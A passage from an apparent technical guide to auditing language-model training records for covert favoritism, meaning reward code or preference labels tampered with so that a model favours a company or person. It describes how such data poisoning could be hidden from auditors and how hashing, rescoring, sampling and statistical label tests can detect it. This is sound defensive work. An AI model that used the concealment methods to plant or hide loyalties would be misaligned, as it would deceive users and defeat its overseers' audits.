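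For covert favoritism, the first and last of these points seem the most important. Lamerton and Roger's audits tested the first directly, and their questioning techniques caught nothing without a principal's name to work from. As for causes, a model that recommends Halden too often may have learned this from reversed labels, a rubric criterion or ordinary web text in pretraining, and its answers could look the same in each case. Casper and colleagues note that knowing who supplied the human feedback can itself point to a bias, for example if the annotators were an unrepresentative group.

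*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for queries. They work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and show how the system would behave in practice. But the paper proposes them as the minimum for any audit, and doesn't settle when an auditor needs more. Google made a stronger claim in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. It's plausible for performance, since reading code is a slow way to find out how accurate a system is. It's much less plausible for a hidden term in the reward code, which a reader can find in minutes but might need many thousands of queries to infer.

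If an auditor's queries show that a model consistently favors one company, that finding holds regardless of what the auditor couldn't see, but finding no favoritism is only weak evidence that there is none. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about tests for dangerous capabilities, where the result depends on which prompting techniques the evaluator tried.

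Access also determines what kind of wrongdoer an audit can catch. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" and describe what each could detect:

| Level | Duration | Training records the auditor sees | Rough cost | Concealment it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements about training | $300,000–600,000 | None that is intentional |
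| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training logs, subsets of training data | $1 million or more | Carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years | Training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic provenance | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | As above, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

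At AAL-2, unlike at AAL-3, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. This may be reasonable if the suspect is an annotator or a contractor, because the company would presumably want to know too, but it's a bad assumption if the suspected principal is the company's chief executive. Brundage and colleagues think that nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. In January 2026 they guessed that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

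### Why developers refuse, and what to offer them

Most refusals cite trade secrets, privacy or security. All three concerns are real, but they don't necessarily prevent an auditor bound to confidentiality from seeing the records. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, including training information, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give outside evaluators deep access instead.

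Reward records are valuable to competitors because the task mix and the weight of each reward term amount to a recipe for the finished model. Merging companies face a similar problem and usually solve it with a "clean team", a group that sees the confidential material but takes no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. An auditor can also work at the developer's offices on a machine with no outside connection. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visiting nuclear sites, as evidence that intrusive inspection can coexist with secrecy. They also point out that AI companies constantly hire researchers from each other, so employees may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets.

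If the developer won't give the auditor any access to the real data, it can supply fake preference pairs in the same format. The auditor uses these to write the analysis, and the developer runs it on the real data and returns the result. This protects the data well, but the auditor has to trust the developer to run the right program on the right files.

Annotator privacy is easier to handle. If each annotator's name is replaced with a fixed code, the auditor can still see which labels came from the same person, and so whether a small group produced most of the pro-Halden labels. The codes don't show whether any of those people worked for Halden, so a third party that both sides trust would have to compare the names with a list of Halden's staff and report only the number of matches.

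Episodes and pairs may contain users' personal details, which the developer will want to remove before sharing the records. The auditor should check how the redaction works, because a program that deletes every personal name will also delete evidence such as the name of a politician the model was trained to favor.

The security objection is strongest for weights, since a thief who copies them has the model. On-site work or an interface that returns only results reduces the risk, but Casper and colleagues warn that some harmless-looking outputs, such as the product of a layer's weights and its activations, could still let someone reconstruct the weights. They suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide. Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor needs protection too, so that the developer can't watch the tests and prepare for them. Anthropic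 and the UK AI Security Institute have tested one such system, OpenMined's PySyft, but only on small models that weren't in production.

Cryptography may eventually remove some of these conflicts. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer first commits to a training data set and a set of weights, and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later request the results of calculations on the committed data. In principle, an auditor could learn what share of comparisons Halden won without reading any of them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes related protocols that certify statistical properties of training data. With either approach, an auditor would still need to know what to count.

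When a developer refuses, without a good reason, to provide records, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, and they cite the standards for financial audits as precedent. In those audits, an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and the same approach seems right here. If a developer refuses to show the discarded labels, the auditor can't report that the labels were clean, though the refusal isn't evidence that anyone tampered with them.

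### Checking that the records are genuine

Suppose that the developer cooperates and hands over an archive. The archive may be incomplete, or someone may have cleaned it up last week.

The simplest protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern hash function. If the developer sent the hash of its preference data to an outside party on the day training began, the auditor can compute the hash of the archived file and compare the two. If they match, the file hasn't changed since that day.

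If a huge file has only one hash, an auditor has to read the whole file to check one record. Developers can avoid this by hashing each record separately, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one hash remains. An auditor who has that final hash can verify any one record among a million with only 20 other hashes.

Records that grow over time, such as edit histories, need a signed log. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so deleting or altering an old entry breaks the chain. A digital signature ties each entry to whoever held the signing key. The person who keeps the log could still rebuild the chain with different contents, so someone outside the company should receive the latest hash at regular intervals.

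All of this has to happen at training time. *AI Integrity* recommends tamper-proof logging and auditable records of where training data came from, and Forethought treats tamper-proof tracking of all training data as part of the strongest available defense against planted loyalties. But in January 2026 the Forethought author suspected that frontier companies neither tracked their training data this way nor took the more basic step of reliably preventing someone from swapping a widely deployed model for another. An auditor in 2026 should therefore expect to find archives without hashes.

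Without hashes, the auditor has to test whether the records are consistent with each other. The labels are used to train a reward model, the reward model and reward code produce scores, and the scores are used to update the policy. The auditor can recompute each step.

To check the first step, the auditor trains a small reward model on the disclosed labels and compares it with the developer's. Suppose the developer's reward model scores answers favoring P 0.41 higher than neutral ones, and the disclosed labels contain 1,000 such comparisons split 500 to 500. The score gap implied by those labels is zero, with a standard error of about 0.06. A gap of 0.41 is more than six standard errors away, so the developer's model probably learned from something outside the disclosed labels. With only 100 comparisons, the standard error would be 0.2, and a gap of 0.41 would only be suspicious.

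A small model won't generalize exactly as a large one does, and two training runs on the same data can differ, so the auditor should refit several times and see how much the results vary. Testing the refitted model on several similar principals would also help. If it disagrees with the developer's model by about the same amount on all of them, its smaller size is a likelier explanation than a hidden bias toward P. Even a good match only shows that the disclosed labels could have produced the reward model. Those labels may themselves be reversed or, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, honest and still slanted.

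For the second step, the auditor rescores logged episodes with the disclosed code and the reward-model checkpoint in use at the time. Rounding differences between machines produce tiny mismatches, and an AI grader may give slightly different scores each time, so the auditor first measures this noise by scoring the same episodes twice. The auditor then checks whether the mismatches between the logged and recalculated scores share a pattern. For example, 297 out of 300 scores might match to within 0.01, while the other three are each 0.3 higher in the log. If all three of those episodes recommend Halden, the auditor should investigate what added 0.3.

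A developer who wanted to hide the bonus could still pass this check by recomputing all the logged scores without the bonus before handing them over. The third step helps to detect this. The auditor starts from a saved checkpoint of the policy, applies the training update with the logged episodes and scores, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. If the developer trained on different scores, the weights won't match. The auditor needs the optimizer's saved state as well as the weights and, for a frontier model, a lot of computing hardware.

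### How many episodes to check

Rescoring every episode would take a lot of compute, so the auditor rescores a random sample. Suppose 1% of the logged episodes had an undisclosed term in their score. A random sample of 300 episodes would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them, almost regardless of the archive's size.

As a rule of thumb, to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one affected episode, the auditor needs 3 divided by the share of episodes affected. That is about 300 episodes for a term that touched 1% of them, 3,000 for 0.1%, and 30,000 for 0.01%. These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every affected episode in the sample. If noise in the grader hides half of them, 300 episodes give only a 78% chance of detecting a term that touched 1%, and the auditor needs about 600.

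Auditors can usually detect a bias toward a principal with a smaller sample, because the term can affect the reward only where the principal's interests come up. Suppose the term touched 0.05% of all episodes, and the principal appears in 1% of them. A random sample of 300 from the whole archive would include an affected episode only 14% of the time. But if every affected episode involves the principal, then 5% of the episodes involving the principal are affected, and a random sample of 59 of those would include an affected one 95% of the time. The auditor should therefore draw one random sample from the whole archive and a separate one from the episodes that concern each plausible principal. The sample from the whole archive is still necessary because a term might reward something that helps the principal without naming it.

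If all 300 random episodes match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the undisclosed term affected less than 1% of the archive. This is weaker assurance than it sounds, because Baumgärtner and colleagues planted only 1% of the preference pairs in the Reddit data, and that was enough for the attack to work on most of their targets. Pairs and episodes aren't the same thing, but there's no obvious reason to think that 1% of episodes is safe.

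The developer should commit to the complete list of episodes, for example by handing over the final hash, before it learns which ones the auditor has picked. Otherwise it could alter just those episodes. The auditor should also check that the list is long enough. If the reinforcement learning ran for 20,000 updates with 512 episodes in each, the archive should contain 10.24 million episodes, and the developer should explain an archive of only 9 million.

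### Research on proving what a model learned from

Proof-of-learning is an early method for letting a developer prove to an outsider what data it trained a model on. The developer saves a series of checkpoints and records which data it used between them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains how a verifier would rerun selected stretches of training and reject the proof if the resulting weights differ too much from the saved ones. Checking every stretch would mean repeating the whole training run, and companies may be reluctant to reveal so many sets of weights.

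Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named the general goal "proof-of-training-data". Their less compute-intensive method relies on the fact that a model temporarily fits examples unusually well just after training on them, so a checkpoint should show traces of the data that the developer says came right before it. They reported catching a wide variety of attempts to cheat. But Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the method was poor at detecting added data. Signs that the declared data was used don't rule out undeclared extra data, which is what someone planting a bias would use.

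Liu and Sharma's own system adds an entry to a signed, append-only log at every training update. The entry contains a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the update, and hashes of the data and the optimizer's state. The system then reruns a random 1% of the updates to check that they give the recorded result. The fingerprints stop a trainer from quietly swapping in different weights between entries. An outsider with the right access can ask whether a given piece of data was used or left out.

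In their tests, the system almost always caught data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts that other researchers have found sufficient for poisoning. Their attempts to alter a finished model of 100 million parameters without changing its fingerprint either barely changed its behavior or badly damaged the model. For a model of 2 billion parameters, the logging slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. Earlier cryptographic proofs took up to a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters.

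It's a promising result, but not yet a tool for auditing rewards at a frontier company. The largest model was small by current standards, and the performance tests covered pretraining, where the data exists in advance. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data during training, and the scores come from separate programs. Such a log could presumably show that an update used a score of 0.8 for a certain episode, but not that the disclosed reward code produced that score, unless the developer logged the scoring in the same way. The practical version also assumes that the trainer can't break into a deliberately obscured program that does the signing, which a well-funded company might be able to do.

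### Who kept the archive

If an employee reversed 100 labels before anyone computed the first hash, the hash will match the reversed labels and the log won't show the change. If that employee also held the signing key, the log would offer no protection. The auditor should therefore also request a list of who could change each record. Ideally, no single person can edit the labels, approve the edit and maintain the log, and the log's keeper doesn't report to the people who run training. If the permissions show that one person could do all three, the auditor should treat every record that person controls as unverified.

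Auditors can use records that the developer doesn't control to find what is missing from its archive. A labeling contractor keeps its own invoices and instructions. If it billed for 120,000 labels and the archive contains 104,000, the missing 16,000 may be ordinary rejects, but the auditor should ask to see them. The auditor can also ask annotators what supervisors told them. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking the use of computing power to uncover training runs that the company didn't mention, comparing internal documents with public ones, and protecting or even paying employees who report what's missing. Computing records are less helpful for finding reward tampering than hidden training runs, because reversing a label or adding a line of reward code uses almost no extra compute.

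### Who can see these records in late 2026

Among public authorities, the European Commission has the strongest claim to these records. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, with an exemption for some open-source models. The documentation must cover the training method, the key design choices, what the model is designed to optimize for, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. Since models optimize for reward, an honest provider has to describe the reward to some extent. But a developer could write a few pages on its reward models and graders without including any labels, rubrics or code.

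Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand further information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and impose fines. The access power might cover reward code, but its wording is about access to the model, so a developer could argue that it excludes the programs that trained the model. Private auditors and customers can't use these powers themselves.

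American state law offers auditors less. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and protects some employees who report dangers, but it doesn't give outside auditors a right to training records. New York City's bias audits, which Casper and colleagues mention as an example of mandatory auditing, cover automated hiring tools, not the reward signals behind a chatbot.

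Voluntary arrangements currently give outside evaluators deeper access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to take in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. In October, Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly when this happens and whether it agrees.

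Whether METR can open the preference labels and reward code depends largely on whether Anthropic's risk teams can. If METR can, the terms seem good enough for a favoritism audit, since a developer couldn't easily suppress the findings.

OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors receive model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. METR is focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

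Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to the request list. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to study whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will see relevant code, data sets and reinforcement-learning results, including rewards and, where available, the models' reasoning. They can also query intermediate checkpoints. This access covers much of what an auditor would need to rescore episodes.

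Access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavorable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It also quotes a safety researcher, Sydney Von Arx, who says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the program in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

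The approved list is a bigger problem for covert favoritism than for most safety questions, because an auditor would want to find some people without the company's help, such as an annotator manager who received an odd instruction or an engineer who noticed an unexplained line in the reward code.

These programs concentrate on alignment, monitoring and loss of control, and none was set up to look for favoritism toward a principal. An evaluator with access to the rewards for one purpose may have no mandate to search them for another. The companies also choose which evaluators to admit. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant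 business with the companies they assess. This concern is most serious when the suspected principal is the company or its leadership. An auditor investigating that suspicion would want access that the company can't withdraw, and in late 2026 only the Commission has anything like it.

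## Testing preference labels

An auditor who has the preference pairs, and has checked that the developer trained on them, can test them for favoritism. Before looking at the labels, the auditor lists the principals who might benefit and comparable ones who wouldn't, and finds the pairs that bear on each. The list has to come first because among a few hundred principals, some will have high win rates by luck, and it's easy to think of a motive afterward. The auditor then compares how often the favorable answer won, and finally has new annotators judge a sample without seeing the recorded labels.

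### Candidates and controls

The candidate list should include anyone who could have influenced the labels and anyone who would gain a lot from a bias in them. For a commercial chatbot, that means the developer, its executives and large investors, its cloud supplier and biggest customers, the labeling contractor and its owners, and governments with leverage over any of these. Each candidate needs a list of aliases, including products, subsidiaries, senior staff, nicknames and names in other languages.

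Each candidate also needs controls, which are principals that resemble it in everything except the suspected motive. For Halden, these would be cloud providers of similar size, price and reputation. For a head of government, they might be the leaders of similar countries. A control that is too close to the candidate, such as a minister in the same cabinet, could benefit from the same bias and so hide it. Any one control may be unusual, so five or more are better. The auditor should fix the lists of candidates and controls before looking at the labels.

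### Finding the pairs that matter

Searching for the principal's name and aliases finds the obvious pairs. The auditor must then judge, without seeing the labels, which answer in each pair favors the principal more, and exclude pairs in which both answers favor it equally.

A language model can do most of this work. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini for a similar job. For 10,000 random pairs from each of several data sets, the model marked which answer showed a given trait more, or that neither did. The paper studied traits such as informality, but "serves Halden's interests" would fit the same procedure.

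Sorting errors weaken the test. If the sorter gets the direction wrong in 10% of pairs, a true win rate of 60% looks like 58%, and the auditor needs about 300 pairs instead of 194 to detect it.

A name search also misses pairs that help the principal without mentioning it, so the sorter should also go through a random sample of the other pairs, or all of them if the budget allows. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) put the cost at $500 for having a language model rate the toxicity of both answers in 378,341 pairs. Sorting by one principal's interests should cost about the same, and a single prompt could cover several principals.

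### Comparing win rates

The auditor now counts how often the favorable answer won for each principal. If answers favorable to Halden won 60% of the time and answers favorable to each of its five controls won between 46% and 54% of the time, Halden deserves a closer look.

Some of the gap may come from style. Movva and colleagues found that answers with headings, lists and bold text won 19 percentage points more often among users of LMArena, a public site where people vote on chatbot answers. If the favorable answers about Halden have more of this formatting, they will win for that reason. The usual remedy is a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of one trait while holding others constant. Movva and colleagues held length constant, and an auditor should probably hold formatting constant too.

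The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the bias and how many principals the auditor tests. The figures below assume an honest rate of 50%, a 5% chance of a false alarm, and an 80% chance of catching a real bias.

| True win rate of favorable answers | Pairs needed for one candidate | Pairs needed for each of 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 113 |
| 60% | 194 | 463 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,860 |
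| 52% | 4,900 | 11,700 |

The numbers in the last column are larger because they correct for multiple testing. An auditor who tests 100 principals at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if none of them is favored. The Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of principals tested, so each of the 100 is tested at the 0.05% level. An auditor with a tip about one principal needs 194 relevant pairs, while an auditor without a tip needs 463 for each of 100 principals, or 46,300 in all.

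Small biases take many pairs to detect and can still matter. In the earlier calculation, a split of 520 to 480 (the 52% row) was enough to double the rate of a behavior that started at 5% when the penalty for drift was low. The table assumes the honest rate is known. If the auditor has to estimate it from a single control set of the same size, distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 390 pairs in each set.

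A cheaper plan is to screen all the candidates on half of the pairs with a lenient threshold, then use the other half to study the few that stand out. If the follow-up reused the screening pairs, a candidate that passed by luck would look less favored when fresh annotators judged those pairs, and the drop would look like tampering.

### Blind relabeling

Answers that favor the principal may have a high win rate because they were better. To check, the auditor has new annotators judge a sample of the pairs, with the two answers in random order and the recorded label hidden. The sample should also include pairs about the controls and about unrelated subjects, so that the annotators can't guess which principal is under suspicion. The annotators follow the original instructions at first, but if those instructions were slanted, only relabeling under neutral ones will expose the bias.

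In the earlier example, honest labels split 1,000 pairs about a principal P 500 to 500, and someone then reversed 100 labels in P's favor. Suppose that any two honest annotators disagree on 25% of these pairs. That seems reasonable. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a recheck of 100 random pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which the checkers rejected the recorded label in 13 and called 18 a tie. Settling the ties by coin flip would put the disagreement at about 22%.

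The recorded labels now favor P in 600 pairs, of which 500 have honest labels and 100 have reversed ones. The fresh annotators disagree with 25% of the honest labels, or 125 pairs. In the reversed pairs, they agree with the original honest judgment 75% of the time, so they disagree with the recorded label in 75 pairs. They therefore disagree with 200 of the 600 labels that favor P and 100 of the 400 that go against P.

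| | Fresh label favors P | Fresh label goes against P |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded label favors P | 400 | 200 |
| Recorded label goes against P | 100 | 300 |

Without tampering, the two kinds of disagreement would balance at 125 each. McNemar's test checks whether they balance. It ignores the 700 pairs on which the labels agree and assumes that each of the other 300 is equally likely to go either way, as honest disagreement would be. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, here 100² / 300, or about 33. By chance alone, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 33 less than once in 100 million tests.

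The difference between the counts, 200 − 100 = 100, also estimates how many labels someone reversed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67 to 133. This estimate doesn't depend on the 25% disagreement rate. If annotators disagreed 40% of the time, the counts would be 260 and 160, which still differ by 100, but the statistic would fall to 24 because of the extra noise.

The test handles honest preferences well, because if P's product really is better, both sets of annotators will favor it and their disagreements will still balance. The test can also detect some tampering in which no labels were reversed. If someone had deleted 167 labels that went against P, leaving 500 for P and 333 against, the fresh annotators would disagree with about 125 of the labels for P and 83 of those against. The statistic would be about 8, and chance produces a value that large roughly four times in 1,000.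 Deleting pairs because of their labels leaves a set in which P did unusually well, and P's advantage shrinks when fresh annotators judge the same pairs.

Relabeling about 230 of the 1,000 pairs gives an 80% chance of detecting this much tampering at the 5% level. But those pairs must be a random sample of the pairs about P. An auditor who relabeled only the pairs that P won would disagree with a quarter of the labels even if no one had tampered with them.

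### When only a few pairs concern a principal

Many principals will appear in only a few dozen pairs. If P's favorable answers won 24 of 40 (60%), an unbiased process would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time. A split of 20 to 20 is also weak evidence of fairness, since it is compatible with true rates from about 34% to 66%. Even a small number of pairs can do damage, as Hillel and colleagues' experiments showed.

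With 40 pairs, someone should read all of them. The auditor can also look for more evidence by pooling a company with its products, subsidiaries and executives, and by adding discarded labels, users' votes and earlier versions of the data set. Another option is to have a panel of fresh annotators judge each pair. When pairs are plentiful, it's better to relabel more of them once each. In the worked example, even a perfectly reliable panel would raise the statistic only from 33 to about 46. When there are no more pairs, a panel is one of the few ways to reduce the noise. If the result is still unclear, the auditor should report the range of win rates consistent with the data and rely more on tests of the reward model.

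### Annotators, batches, vendors and dates

Suppose 50 annotators each judged 20 of the 1,000 pairs. An honest annotator favors P in about 10 of the 20. If ten annotators picked P every time, they account for all 100 extra wins, and coin flips would produce a record like theirs about once in a million tries. If someone instead switched two labels to P for each of the 50 annotators, each annotator favors P about 12 times. An honest annotator reaches 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so no individual record looks suspicious. The overall split is 600 to 400 in both cases.

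If the bias is concentrated, the auditor can trace it to particular people or files. An evenly spread bias shows up only in the total, and it could come from an instruction that everyone received, a program that edited labels after collection, an opinion that all the annotators share, or answers that were actually better. The auditor can ask the original annotators to judge some of their own pairs again. If their new judgments contradict the recorded labels mainly where those labels favor P, someone probably changed the labels after the annotators submitted them.

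The auditor can group labels the same way by batch, labeling vendor and date. If Halden's win rate jumps for two weeks in March while its controls stay flat, the auditor should check what changed in those weeks. If the jump occurs in a single file that mixes many annotators' work, someone with access to the file is a more likely cause than the annotators.

Each extra grouping tested increases the chance of a false alarm. An honest annotator has only a 2% chance of favoring P in at least 15 of 20 pairs, but among 50 honest annotators, there's about a 65% chance that at least one will.

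People also honestly differ. Movva and colleagues fitted a model to Community Alignment, a data set that records who made each choice. The model gives every annotator a separate preference for each trait and measures how widely those preferences vary. They varied most on paragraphs versus bulleted lists, where most people preferred lists but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. An auditor could fit the same model with "favors Halden" as the trait and check whether annotators vary more on Halden than on its controls. The researchers didn't try it on a named principal.

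Where language models wrote the answers, the auditor should also group the pairs by the model that wrote the winner. Xiao and Aranguri studied pairs used to train OLMo 2, an open model. The answers came from 20 language models, and GPT-4o picked the winners. The trained model sometimes complied with harmful requests that it should have refused. Winning answers from a few source models were heavily overrepresented among the pairs most closely linked to this behavior. Removing all the data from the top four source models and retraining cut the rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to as little as 1.2%. The behavior had nothing to do with loyalty, but the same approach would apply directly to a vendor's labels that favor one company.

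### Describing a data set in words

The tests so far need a list of principals who might be favored. Several other methods produce a written description of what the labels reward, which might reveal a principal that nobody thought of.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, have a language model propose rules that would explain the label on each pair, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, and the method keeps the rules that best reproduce the labels. These rules form a short "constitution" that an auditor can read in a minute.

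The researchers first tested the method on 30 invented pairs whose labels followed three arbitrary rules, one of which was to prefer cats over dogs. The resulting constitutions often came close to the true rules. This was their closest test of favoritism toward a named entity, but it was easy because each rule governed a third of the data. To look for biases in real data, they then generated 400 candidate rules from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 pairs from three sources. A rule favoring numbered lists correctly predicted 73% of the choices it applied to in one source and 72% in another. Rules favoring overly long answers correctly predicted about 57% in two of the sources.

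With its default settings, the method would probably miss a planted principal, because it discards any rule relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. If 1% of the pairs concern Halden, it would discard "prefer answers that recommend Halden". The auditor can lower the threshold or, better, run the method on the Halden pairs alone and then on each control's pairs, and compare the resulting constitutions. This seems workable with small sets. The researchers wrote separate constitutions for two LMArena users from 9 and 12 labels, and each one predicted its own user's choices better than the other's, but they had too few labels to check this on unseen pairs. Finding a rule that matches the labels also doesn't prove that annotators followed it, because several constitutions can explain the same labels equally well.

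*What's In My Human Feedback?* finds differences between answers before using the labels. For each pair of answers, its method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and passes the result to a sparse autoencoder. This small network re-expresses the numbers as features, only a few of which are active for any one pair, so that people can often name each one. Movva and colleagues used 32 features per data set, with about four active per pair. A language model then describes each feature, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred.

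They applied it to seven data sets. These few features captured about two-thirds of the predictive power of an ordinary reward model. In a subset of pairs where annotators had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched an active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. In LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, often because the rival answer was toxic. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on other skills didn't measurably change. So the feature's description had led them to labels that affected the reward model.

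The researchers report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, but it has the same weakness with rare principals. The rarest feature among the examples they list concerned answers about abortion. It occurred in 4% of the pairs in a data set whose annotators were encouraged to raise contentious topics. The method has only 32 features to cover everything, so a company that comes up in 1% of pairs is unlikely to get its own. Their main tests included no feature for a named principal.

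Two other projects use sparse features from inside a language model. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) counted how often each feature fires on winning and on losing answers, and used the features with the largest gaps to build a small reward model for truthfulness and safety. The count alone would be a quick check on the Halden pairs. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on to satisfy a public preference data set by turning features up or down. The add-on relied far more on style and formatting than on concepts such as honesty. In their 2-billion-parameter model, switching off a style feature hurt the training objective nearly 37 times as much, on average, as switching off one related to honesty, ethics or safety. Neither project looked for named entities. The second project's results suggest that a description of a whole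 data set will mostly be about style, which is another reason to describe the pairs about each principal separately.

### Tracing a reward to particular labels

Influence functions trace a reward model's behavior back to the labels that contributed to it. The auditor writes a small validation set of pairs that show how an unbiased reward model should behave. For Halden, these could be pairs in which an even-handed comparison is preferred to a sales pitch. The influence of a training pair is the rate at which the reward model's loss on the validation set would change if that pair counted slightly more in training. A high positive value means the pair pushes the reward model away from even-handedness.

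The influence of pair *i* is −g · H⁻¹ · gᵢ, where g is the gradient of the validation loss (how the loss responds to each of the model's parameters), gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on pair *i*, and H describes how sharply the total training loss curves. Computing H exactly is infeasible for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took 11 hours and the final calculation took 92 seconds. The compression doesn't depend on the validation set, so an auditor could try one set for each of 100 candidates with little extra computation.

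To test the method, they reversed labels among 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs to favor longer answers (6.6% of the labels) or flattering ones (4.2%), and trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the method's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen reversed label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen untouched one. Guessing gives 0.5. The method scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, while the other scoring methods scored about 0.6. As few as 50 validation pairs were enough, but the AUC fell to 0.62 when those pairs came from a different data set.

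An AUC of 0.80 is much more useful once the auditor has narrowed the search. If the scores of reversed and untouched labels follow bell curves of equal width, flagging the 1,000 most suspicious of 100,000 pairs would catch only about 13 of 100 reversed labels. Flagging the 100 most suspicious of the 1,000 pairs about P would catch about 38 of them, while flagging 100 of those pairs at random would catch about 10. The auditor could then read the flagged pairs first.

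Min and colleagues also ran the method on the original HH-RLHF labels. People rechecked the 100 pairs that looked most biased toward length and judged 47 mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 in the random sample. As far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with these labels. Untampered data contains mistakes too, and the method is good at finding them, so a batch of bad labels about Halden is evidence of tampering only if the same search on the controls finds fewer. Min and colleagues studied bias toward length and flattery, not toward a named entity.

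Xiao and Aranguri look for suspect training pairs using a language model's internal activity instead of gradients. For each pair, they average the activity while the model reads the winning answer and subtract the average for the losing one. They calculate the same kind of difference between answers that show the unwanted behavior and answers that don't, then flag the training pairs whose difference points in the same direction as the behavior's. Ranking all 378,341 pairs this way cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method.

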